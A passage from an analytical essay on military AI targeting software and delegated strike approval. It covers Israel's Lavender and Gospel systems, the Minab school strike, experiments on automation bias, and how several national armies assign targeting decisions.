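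| 50 | 1 | 14 minutes 24 seconds |
| 10,000 | 10 | 43 seconds |

A rule that only a general may approve strikes can prevent careful judgment, because a long enough list of recommended targets leaves the general too little time to consider each one. Delegating the approvals to ten majors gives each strike ten times as much attention from the person who approves it, enough to watch some video and perhaps telephone a unit near the target.

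The majors would lack some of what the general had. If the headquarters has one lawyer, all ten approving officers must share that lawyer, who still has only 43 seconds for each target. Each major also sees only part of the target list. Two of them might approve strikes at opposite ends of a street within the same hour, each assuming that the residents will run to the other end. A general who saw both requests might notice the conflict if there were enough time.

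The averages also overstate the time officers have during busy periods, because targets don't arrive evenly. If half of the thousand appear in the first two hours of an offensive, a single officer has about 14 seconds for each of them. A headquarters that finds it can approve more strikes may also ask the software for more recommendations. If the list grows to 10,000, ten officers will again have 43 seconds for each target.

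It might be better to let the majors reject targets and approve the clear cases, and to send only the 50 hardest to the general, who would then have more than 14 minutes for each. This would work only if the majors could tell which cases were hard, and a major who saw only the launcher would think the farmhouse was a clear case.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives an example in which human analysts find a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds fifty in a day. These figures are invented, and real ones vary. One officer could review fifty targets a day properly. But Shereshevsky, in work with Yuval Shany, worries that software removes some of the restraint on attacks even if every strike is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets without requiring them, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone,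 partly because they could not find them all or get round to attacking them.

Delegation can also increase the total harm, even if it improves the decision about each target. When only a few senior officers may approve strikes, their working hours limit the number of strikes, and adding officers raises that limit. Shereshevsky admits that nobody knows whether a government intent on widespread destruction would cause much less of it without the software.

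### The order of 7 October 2023

Israel changed who could approve strikes and how it found targets. In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation, Kingsley (2024) described an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas-led attack on Israel. It let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. According to Common Dreams, the order let the military target thousands of junior fighters and minor military sites that had not been the focus of earlier campaigns. The military could also attack ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until they were alone outside as it had before.

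The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation reported that mid-ranking officers had never before had the authority to approve strikes that put so many civilians at risk. For some strikes on senior Hamas leaders, the military accepted a risk to more than 100 civilians. An order of 8 October allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, enough for 25 strikes at the full limit of 20 civilians each. Dawn, carrying a Reuters report, says that the military removed its cumulative daily limit. Summaries of the investigation differ on whether the 500 figure replaced that limit or was itself the limit that the military removed.

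All these figures come from one investigation. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped select and vet targets, which is a large number of sources for a story about secret orders. The Israeli military did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. The summaries don't specify which ranks count as "mid-ranking" or how many officers received the new authority. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how much time went into each approval.

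### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military also used software to supply targets. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described a system called Lavender that identifies people as suspected militants (Fortune, 2024). A second system, Habsora, usually translated as "the Gospel", identifies buildings. A third, Where's Daddy?, alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list comes home, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

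The account of Lavender relies on six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking the reasons or the raw intelligence behind them. One source described people as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male, according to an extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024). At that pace, one officer could approve a thousand names in under six hours.

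+972 also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, which would be a thousand people in a list of ten thousand. If officers only confirmed that each target was male, as the source described, then assigning more officers or spending seven minutes on each name instead of 20 seconds would have helped very little. That check would catch a woman on the list but not a man whom the software had mistaken for a militant.

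The Israeli army gives a different account. It confirms that its intelligence officers use AI but says that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, the army has procedures that encourage critical use of such systems. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal expert interviewed by SIGNAL Media, has taken part in deliberations in which a team weighed the intelligence, risks and legality of an attack after a system had found a target. He calls the Gospel a support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard.

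Outside analysts also doubt parts of the story. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, considered it unlikely that Habsora was as sophisticated and autonomous as reports suggested. Kahn and colleagues think the account of operators having only seconds to decide "was likely incorrect". Citing later Washington Post reporting, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept.

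If they are right, the six officers' account is somewhat less persuasive, but the concern about who decided remains. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence adds thousands of names to a list, including many wrong ones, before any approving officer sees any of them. Israel is known to have used AI to help find targets, but whether its officers usually examined the results remains disputed. The two sides could be describing different units or different months.

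The head of an Israeli intelligence unit had complained in a pseudonymous book of a "human bottleneck" in both finding targets and approving them, according to Progressive Hub's *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign* and The Conversation. Software such as Lavender eased the bottleneck in finding targets, and the order of 7 October eased the one in approving them. Kingsley attributes the order to surprise at the attack and fear of another, and the reports do not show that the leadership issued it to keep up with the software. Still, the order made the software more useful, because an army can do little with a long list of junior fighters if only a general may approve strikes on their homes.

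### The Iran war and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven on a larger scale after it went to war with Iran alongside Israel on 28 February 2026. Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and struck thousands of targets in a short period. Kahn and colleagues, who cite Bloomberg for this, call such systems a key part of how the United States struck so many targets so quickly. In this account, the software sped up senior officers' decisions, so approvals did not necessarily move down the ranks.

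On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to a military intelligence record that was not updated after the site changed.

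AI's role in the Minab school strike is less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who blamed faulty intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarised those findings in a partisan newsletter under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes further than the findings, since the officials listed AI as one of several causes.

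The Pentagon has not published the review. When The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported on the strike in September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for it. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is plausible, but he was speaking as an outsider.

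He may well be right, but that would explain very little. If the record described the site as military, a general would have made the same mistake as a major, however long they took, unless one of them asked for a recent photograph. The people best placed to prevent the strike were whoever should have updated the record and the analysts who might have checked it, and the reported staff cuts left fewer people in such jobs. On this evidence, the main problem was that old information passed through a fast process. The claim that the software made matters worse, for instance by making an old record look like a new recommendation, is at most an allegation.

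Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The expansion makes some sense, because software that compares each record with the latest satellite image could flag a building that has become a school. But this would work only if somebody supplied the latest image and the checking software didn't rely on the same outdated record as the software that recommended the target.

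On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions. Oliverio (2026) reported the hearing for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witnesses warned about a general risk, and their testimony did not settle what the software did at Minab.

In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose after the military introduced the software. This is evidence against the claim that such software makes strikes more precise, but much weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase, because Donald Trump was loosening control over strikes outside war zones during the same years. New software and wider delegation arrived together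 in Somalia, as they did in Gaza, so it is hard to attribute the harm to either one.

### What experiments show about automation bias

The claim that officers approve whatever software recommends describes automation bias, which psychologists can test for. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest test in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, practised on five, and then identified ten more with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, with both the source and whether the advice was right chosen at random. Some advisers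 had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others were still in testing. Respondents could then keep or change their answer.

They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent among those who knew most. People with moderate knowledge thus seemed to rely on the AI more than those who knew least. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the rate by only 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5.

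The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. These figures therefore include both reasonable and excessive reliance on the advice. The respondents were also members of the public, whereas the people who approve strikes have had years of training.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

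Training may explain the gap, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they admit they can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, but the civilians got only 52 per cent, about what they would have got by guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, though probably not perfectly.

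The cadets responded sensibly to information about the adviser, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it had not. Whether the adviser was a machine made almost no difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than bias. This figure is probably much too high. The cadets' 516 trials almost exactly match the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design would produce, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer and there was nothing to change.

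Two other studies tested military personnel with something closer to a real decision to strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were at risk. The difference disappeared when they received more detail about the underlying information. Shereshevsky reports "no evidence of automation bias" and calls the work a single study with clear limitations. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion but does not give the effect's size.

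The Israeli result shows aversion to the algorithm only relative to human analysts. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of strikes that analysts recommend and 80 per cent of those that software recommends. They would be showing aversion to the algorithm, but they could still be approving most recommendations from both sources without careful review.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 Australian trainee officers play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger, who might be aiming a rifle or only holding a camera. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those recognition software produces. The labels made no significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly, even when the labels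 were wrong, though what the stranger carried often made a large difference.

The trainees could see the rifle for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that people check for themselves when they can, and that a warning may help.

Evidence on serving senior officers is thinner. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust was higher when the AI had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control or international oversight. That contradicts the idea that officers defer to machines uncritically, but the survey covered hypothetical systems and doesn't show how officers would respond to a real recommendation.

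### From the laboratory to the command post

These experiments make it hard to argue that soldiers always defer to software. They also suggest that training, honest information about testing and access to the underlying evidence can reduce misplaced trust or distrust. But none of them reproduces the conditions in which an officer might approve a thousand strikes.

In the aircraft experiments, the AI was wrong at random, half the time. Real systems are right much more often, which makes their mistakes harder to catch. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 300 good recommendations in a row is more likely to miss a bad one than a cadet who sees ten, half of them wrong.

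The participants could also often check the answer by looking at the screen, which showed details such as the aircraft's wings or the rifle. An officer approving a strike on a house may have only a summary that the same software compiled, and no independent view of who lives there. Experiments on this kind of error test whether people will trust a machine over their own eyes, but officers in many headquarters cannot see the target for themselves.

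The aircraft experiments also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. These errors matter a great deal for ranked lists, because an officer can accept no bad advice and still fail to ask about a target that the software left out or about children whom a target's record doesn't mention.

Pressure could make officers more or less likely to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction, which should make officers readier to refuse a doubtful strike. But a headquarters that measures success by the number of targets hit would encourage them to approve it. A survey that takes cadets a median of 12 minutes and earns them a few bonus points cannot show which pressure would have more effect over a twelve-hour shift.

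Experiments on individuals also do not measure the effect of orders. Kahn and colleagues argue that if standard procedures require staff to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers responsible for those procedures are at fault, not the operator's psychology. A major who spends 20 seconds on each target may be biased or exhausted, or may be following a general's orders.

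## How allied, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian forces distribute decisions

Armies differ in how long a major may look at a target and whether the major may refuse it. Four questions help to compare them: how much initiative doctrine gives subordinates, who approves attacks in practice, what national policy on AI requires of people, and where AI is likely to move the decision. Governments mostly publish their doctrine and AI policy but keep largely secret who approves attacks in practice. Any answer to the last question is a forecast.

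### Britain

The British Army adopted mission command in the late 1980s, but the level at which British strikes are approved has varied widely. In August 2015 an RAF drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, where Parliament had not yet authorised air strikes. The defence secretary, Michael Fallon, authorised the operation himself. In the same months, ministers left approval of ordinary strikes in Iraq to officers in the chain of command, although the RAF was flying the same type of drone there.

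The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". People can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand, so the captain at the river would comply by choosing the area and the timer. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the UK government said it has no fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that work without such involvement or outside human responsibility. This is hard to disprove, because British officials judge how much involvement is enough to keep a weapon out of that category. A later rulebook for the British forces, quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, calls for "appropriate human oversight", but neither phrase specifies the rank of the person responsible for it.

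In mid-2026 ministers began to re-examine the policy, and some officials wanted human involvement to be optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must always be a human in the loop, but also that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". The 2022 wording already allows attacks that nobody watches, provided somebody set the limits. Either the officials want to drop even that requirement, or they have been reading the policy more strictly than it is written, as many American officials do with theirs. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, say the next government had "doubled down" on AI by October.

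Britain's largest project in this field is the Digital Targeting Web, meant to connect "sensors", "deciders" and "effectors" across all the services. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* puts the pledged funding at more than a billion pounds, with a first usable version due in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars, quotes a description of the web as a secure cloud that AI manages under the supervision of "clever people". Among other things, the web would rank targets and assign them to weapons from any service.

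Allocating targets across units raises the question of who should approve a strike, which the older arrangements did not. Suppose the river captain's drone finds the rocket launcher at the farmhouse and the web offers the target to an artillery battery forty kilometres away, in another brigade. The captain has watched the farm for two days. The battery commander controls the weapon but has never heard of the farm, and a headquarters above them both could also claim the decision. Somebody has to write the rule by which the software routes requests for approval, and that rule will determine the rank of the person who decides on thousands of strikes. RUSI wants the ministry to publish the web's reference architecture, mainly so that industry can build to it. Publication might also show outsiders which level of command approves strikes.

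### Australia's system of control

Australia argued that the diplomats' view of human control was too narrow. In its 2018 *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva asked for talks that took account of "how human control is exercised in modern militaries". The following March, Australia submitted a paper to the CCW expert group describing what it called a system of control, with nine stages.

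In *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Sanders, 2024), Lauren Sanders, a former legal officer in the Australian Army, explains the idea using a soldier's rifle. A government decided to buy it, testers confirmed that it shoots straight, lawyers checked it, instructors taught the soldier its limits, and a commander's orders say when to fire. The nine stages apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. They begin with the government's strategic priorities, pass through testing, legal review and rules of engagement, and end with an evaluation after the attack that feeds back into the earlier stages. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) lists "weapon use parameters" as the sixth stage, which would include the river captain's limits of four attacks and forty minutes.

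Nobody therefore has to be in control at the moment of the strike. Sanders accepts that a weapon could lawfully kill with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, if the earlier controls were good enough. For example, judging whether civilian harm would be excessive depends on time, place and the state of the battle, and cannot be reduced to a calculation. A weapon that cannot make this judgment needs a control, set by people during programming or deployment, that stops it attacking where the judgment would be required.

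Sanders also sees two weaknesses. The system largely describes what a modern military does anyway, so an army can comply without changing anything. And when many people share control, each may assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem. A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. If each of nine stages has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that the munition confuses ambulances with troop carriers, and the stages check independently, the chance that at least one notices is

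1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.96.

If all nine stages rely on the same test report, the chance stays at 30 per cent. A diagram of the stages looks equally reassuring whether or not they share a report.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) requires every AI capability to have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who is responsible for it at its current stage in the life cycle. This officer may delegate authority down the chain of command but remains accountable, and must document delegations and any handover to the next Accountable Officer. The officer must also ensure that an appropriate "control model" applies, which can range from direct human oversight to machines teaming with machines.

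An army that delegates needs a written record of who holds which authority, and few public AI policies require one. In the Australian policy, a footnote gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples of Accountable Officers. These are people who buy and look after equipment. A colonel who approves a strike is accountable for that contribution, as all officials are, but it is unclear whether the colonel ever becomes the Accountable Officer. An official in Canberra might therefore decide how much say the colonel gets.

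The policy leaves a gap for officers in the field because no published Australian doctrine says whether a commander acting on an ally's targeting recommendation should work to the ally's standard or Australia's. The Cove illustrates this with a scenario in which an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94 and a commander has ninety seconds to decide. The recommendation rests on sixteen hours of surveillance analysis by allied officers the commander has never met. The commander asks the legal officer which standard applies and authorises the strike.

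The article proposes that the operator read out the model's name, its confidence and the origin of its data, and that the commander repeat each before approving. A second officer would have to agree to strikes above a set level of risk. The legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and whether Australian rules permit the strike, whatever standard the ally's tool reflects. They could do all this in ninety seconds only if they had rehearsed it. In the meantime, according to The Cove, Australian commanders in coalitions work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool, so in a case like this an American software setting matters more than Australian policy.

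### France, Germany and NATO's caveats

France defines "fully autonomous" weapons much more narrowly than the United States does. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee defined them as weapons that can change their own rules for attacking targets, beyond the framework they were given, and act without a human commander assessing the situation. France has renounced these weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones as long as commanders set their missions and limits and retain control. France would class the river munitions as partly autonomous because they cannot move the boundary of their own box, but under the American directive they would be autonomous weapons.

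France's commitment also makes command, rather than an operator, responsible for human judgment. A brigade commander who defined the mission and its limits could meet it even if no operator was watching a screen. French officers say they follow a version of mission command that they call subsidiarity, so the responsible commander might be quite junior, but French policy does not specify the level of command.

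Germany, where mission command began, sets limits on obedience in its Soldiers Act, while other armies mostly leave them to general law. Under the act, a soldier who ignores an order that violates human dignity is not guilty of disobedience, and a soldier must not obey an order that would be a crime. The coalition government formed in 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control. The word "completely" could still allow many weapons with little human control, since somebody launches every munition.

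German practice in Afghanistan was stricter than the doctrine for some people and looser for others. Until 2009 soldiers carried a card that told them to shout warnings in several languages before firing in most situations. Yet on the night of 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein was able to order an American air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz river. His authority to do so depended on telling the aircrew that his troops were in contact with the enemy, which they were not. This claim got him the aircraft without a longer approval process at NATO headquarters. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel.

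NATO gives its members a common philosophy of command. Its AI principles, as The Cove reproduces them, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. The members also agree common rules of engagement for each operation. Each government may then add caveats, which are national limits on where its forces may go and what they may do. Dozens of caveats applied in Afghanistan. In Libya in 2011, only eight of the 28 allies carried out air strikes. In coalition air headquarters, officers known as red-card holders can refuse a target on behalf of their country, even when the coalition's commander has approved it.

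Suppose the river brigade belongs to a NATO force, and the drone company comes from a country that forbids any strike expected to kill a civilian. The brigade commander may approve up to three expected civilian deaths and judges that destroying the rocket launcher justifies two, but cannot make the drone company fire. A company from another country could fire, but its munitions would take ten minutes to arrive and the launcher will leave in thirteen, so the commander has three minutes to arrange the strike. NATO bought a version of the Maven software for its operational headquarters in 2025. If such a system is to recommend weapons as well as targets, somebody has to enter every national caveat and keep the list current. If a caveat were missing, the system would recommend a strike that one government has forbidden, and with only minutes to act, a tired staff officer might pass it on.

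Caveats are also the best evidence that governments can specify whose judgment counts when they want to. Governments write them for particular operations, in secret, to protect themselves from their allies' decisions.

### China

Commanders in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) share authority with political commissars, officers who represent the Communist Party. Party committees inside units make the important decisions by consensus, even during combat, according to a paper summarised in Air University's *PLA Organization and Command Culture*. A commander may make an urgent tactical decision alone but must justify it to the committee afterwards. Lim (2026) describes the same emergency exception and adds that the commissar also gives an opinion on the commander's performance. A Chinese captain at the ford could therefore attack without asking, but he would know that a committee would review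 the decision afterwards. He would have less reason to take a risk than an American captain, whose superiors are expected to accept honest mistakes under the American manual.

A commissar can also take command in combat. During the clash with Vietnam at Johnson South Reef in March 1988, the commissar of the frigate *Yingtan* took over from the captain in directing the action. Since 2018 the Chinese navy has let commissars hold the title of "mission commander", previously held only by military commanders. A treaty that required "commanders" to exercise judgment could thus apply in China to a party official, or to a committee that decided collectively.

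The Chinese Communist Party's complaints about its officers suggest why it hesitates to delegate. Since about 2015, Chinese military newspapers have repeated a slogan, the "five incapables", to criticise officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Mission command requires all five abilities. Small Wars Journal's *The Limits of China’s NCO Corps and Future Warfare* (2026) finds that Chinese sergeants are better trained than they were but still work within a centralised culture, which could hamper them when communications break down.

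Some Chinese officers have nonetheless studied mission command. In 2022 four mid-ranking officers published an exploratory article on its theory in *China Military Science*, the army's leading doctrinal journal. An American paper carried by China in Arms treats the article as significant because the academy that publishes the journal advises the top military leadership directly. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...*, read a wider range of Chinese military writing for the research organisation RAND. They found that some PLA researchers want mission command because new technology and large volumes of data overload the people at the top, but they expect adoption to be uneven because mission command conflicts with the party's wish for control.

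They describe three futures. In the first, Beijing trusts its officers and the army becomes faster and harder to paralyse. In the second, central command continues and decisions stay slow. The third seems the most dangerous, because senior leaders approve of delegation but middle-ranking commanders don't trust their subordinates, and some units exceed their authority. The fuller RAND study, as quoted in Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), calls this a "faulty hybrid" and warns of more aggressive behaviour at the front without direction from the centre. Both versions describe skip-echelon command, in which senior leaders send orders straight to a low-level unit, bypassing everyone in between, which could leave the unit with autonomy "in name only".

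AI could support either centralised or delegated command in the PLA. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) describes the PLA as poised to use advanced and highly resilient command information systems. With a clear picture from every unit, a general could more easily skip echelons and direct a company from a thousand kilometres away. But the Party might prefer autonomous weapons to lieutenants who act on their own initiative, because a weapon has no political views and a headquarters can fix its limits in advance. Such weapons would give China some of the speed of mission command without requiring it to trust junior officers. This is an inference from how the command system works, not a policy that China has announced. An organisation so anxious about control might also be anxious about a weapon it cannot recall.

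It isn't clear from China's public policy which way it will go. In 2018 China supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but one of its criteria for such a weapon was that nobody could stop it once it had started. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria "technologically and logically implausible". The ban would constrain hardly anyone, because few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop.

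Most of the accessible analysis of Chinese command comes from the United States, which plans for war with China. T2COM (2025), the U.S. Army's training command, credits the dual system with cohesion and accountability but also lists weaknesses that American forces "could exploit". Analysts looking for such weaknesses will tend to find rigidity. The dissertation *China's Command Revolution* argues that American observers have underestimated the PLA, and that central control can coexist with initiative within limits. The PLA has not fought a war since 1979, so no one has observed how its current captains make decisions in combat.

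### Russia and Ukraine

Russian doctrine gives one commander the decision and expects subordinates to carry it out, largely through rehearsed drills. Subordinates show initiative by choosing and timing the drill well. Russia takes a similar position on autonomous weapons. Its March 2019 paper to the expert group, which Reaching Critical Will archives under Russia's name, placed the choice with whoever prepares the attack. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* summarises the rule as leaving the decision whether and how to use such a weapon to "a person planning the military operation". The rule is permissive, since a planner at an army headquarters could satisfy it days before the weapon is launched, but it is more specific about which human decides than the American or British wording.

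The drone war in Ukraine has forced Russia to let drone crews choose many targets themselves. Both sides fly thousands of small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target by live video. A crew of three or four may see a supply truck for less than a minute, and no general can approve each attack. In 2024 the defence ministry created a centre called Rubicon, whose crews move between sectors and hunt Ukrainian drone pilots and supply vehicles. The ministry decides where the crews go and which kinds of target matter, and the crews pick the individual targets. If reports about the V2U munition are right, it picks individual targets itself, so its crews no longer make that choice.

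Russian superiors can still override local expertise. In September 2024 two well-known drone specialists, Dmitry Lysakovsky and Sergei Gritsai, died near Pokrovsk after their commander broke up their drone unit and sent them on an infantry assault. They had recorded a video blaming him. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson were coordinated and amounted to crimes against humanity, so crews acting on their own do not explain every abuse.

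Ukraine's military, which inherited Soviet practices, adopted mission command along with other NATO practices after 2014. Its drone crews are often less independent than their reputation suggests, though many raised their own money and built their own equipment. The drone's video commonly also goes to a battalion or brigade command post, where an officer watching several screens can tell the crew what to hit. When that happens, someone two echelons above the pilot makes the decision, and the pilot flies the drone and takes a last look at the target.

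The government in Kyiv also influences which targets crews choose. Under a scheme that it expanded in 2025, units earn points for hits confirmed on video and exchange them for drones and other equipment. When the government doubled the points for killing a Russian soldier from six to twelve, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister in charge, said that priorities at the front quickly changed. The rules of engagement had not changed, and no crew had received an order. A target's value in a ranking formula influences choices in the same way, except that crews in the Ukrainian scheme can see how many points each target is worth.

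Ukraine added AI to the final stage of drone flights because of jamming. Radio links to low-flying drones often fail in the last few hundred metres, where jammers near the target or the ground itself can block the signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target and locks the software onto it. The software then follows that patch of the image and steers the drone, even if the link fails. Published estimates of the hit rate are roughly 10 to 20 per cent without this guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it, though much of the information comes from people who build or buy the drones.

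The human decision comes very late in this arrangement. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second.

| Distance at which the pilot locks on | Time without human control if the link fails at once |
|---|---|
| 300 metres | 11 seconds |
| 500 metres | 18 seconds |
| 2 kilometres | 72 seconds |

At the river, twenty-one minutes passed between the corporal's launch and the strike. In 18 seconds, an ambulance is unlikely to take the place of a tank, but a soldier may surrender or a child may run out of a doorway. The American directive would class such a drone as semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the target. In practice, this form of AI makes the judgment of the pilot, the lowest-ranking person in the chain, more likely to take effect.

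The pilot may no longer choose the target if the software is allowed to look for another one after losing its lock. For example, a drone might lose track of a truck behind a barn and then select a different vehicle without the pilot. Russian and Ukrainian developers are working towards drones that search an area on their own. With such drones, the important decision would pass from the pilot to whoever defines the area and the target type, probably an officer at a command post. Ukrainian officials generally say that a person should decide on a strike, but Fedorov was already calling fully autonomous drones a logical next step in 2023.

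There is plenty of evidence on the Ukrainian and Russian armies, but its quality is poor. Ukrainian units raise funds with videos of successful attacks and seldom publish mistakes. Much of what outsiders know about Russian crews comes from Ukrainian officers, who are fighting them, or from Russian military bloggers, who have favourites and grudges.

### Whether democracies delegate and autocracies centralise

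NATO members and Australia endorse mission command in their doctrine, while China and Russia are wary of it. Decisions about strikes follow this division much less closely. A British minister personally authorised the killing of one man in Syria, and the American president was among those who had to approve strikes in Yemen, whereas Russian drone crews choose targets every day.

Ukraine's forces combine tight central control with extensive delegation. In June 2025 its security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in lorries, an operation that took eighteen months and that President Volodymyr Zelensky oversaw personally. A few weeks earlier Oleksandr Shyrshyn, a battalion commander in the 47th Brigade, had publicly asked to be relieved because of what he called stupid orders from above. On the same front, crews needed only their own commander's permission to pick targets.

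The type of target predicts who approves a strike better than the type of government does. Leaders reserve decisions about politically dangerous targets and rare weapons for themselves, and they leave common targets that appear only briefly to whoever sees them. Cheap drones have multiplied the number of these brief, common targets for every army that uses them.

The political systems still differ in what happens to a subordinate who refuses or complains. Shyrshyn complained under his own name while still in command, and a German soldier has a legal defence for refusing certain orders. Lysakovsky and Gritsai made their complaint in a video to be released if they died. Soldiers of any rank are a better check on a machine's recommendation if they can refuse or complain. Democracies do not always protect soldiers who do so, and three years of war with a larger enemy had strained that protection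 in Ukraine too.

### One phrase in eight chains of command

| Force | Initiative in doctrine | Who approves attacks in practice | Human role in AI policy | Where AI may move the decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Mission command | Anyone from an officer in the field to the defence secretary | "Context-appropriate" involvement | Wherever the targeting web sends the request | Public policy, secret authorities |
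| France | Subsidiarity | Varies by operation | Command retains control | To the commander who sets the limits | Clear on policy, thin on practice |
| Germany | Mission command, with a right to refuse some orders | National limits; a colonel at Kunduz in 2009 | No lethal weapon completely outside human control | Unclear | Mainly one old case |
| NATO | Mission command | Alliance commanders, unless a country refuses | "Appropriate" judgment and care | To headquarters, within caveats | Good for past wars |
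| Australia | Mission command | Often officers in a coalition | An Accountable Officer for each capability | To procurement officials or an ally's software | Public policy, no published standard for approvals |
| China | Central, with emergency exceptions | Commander, commissar and party committee | A ban on a very narrow class | To headquarters, or to machines with preset limits | Mostly American; no recent war |
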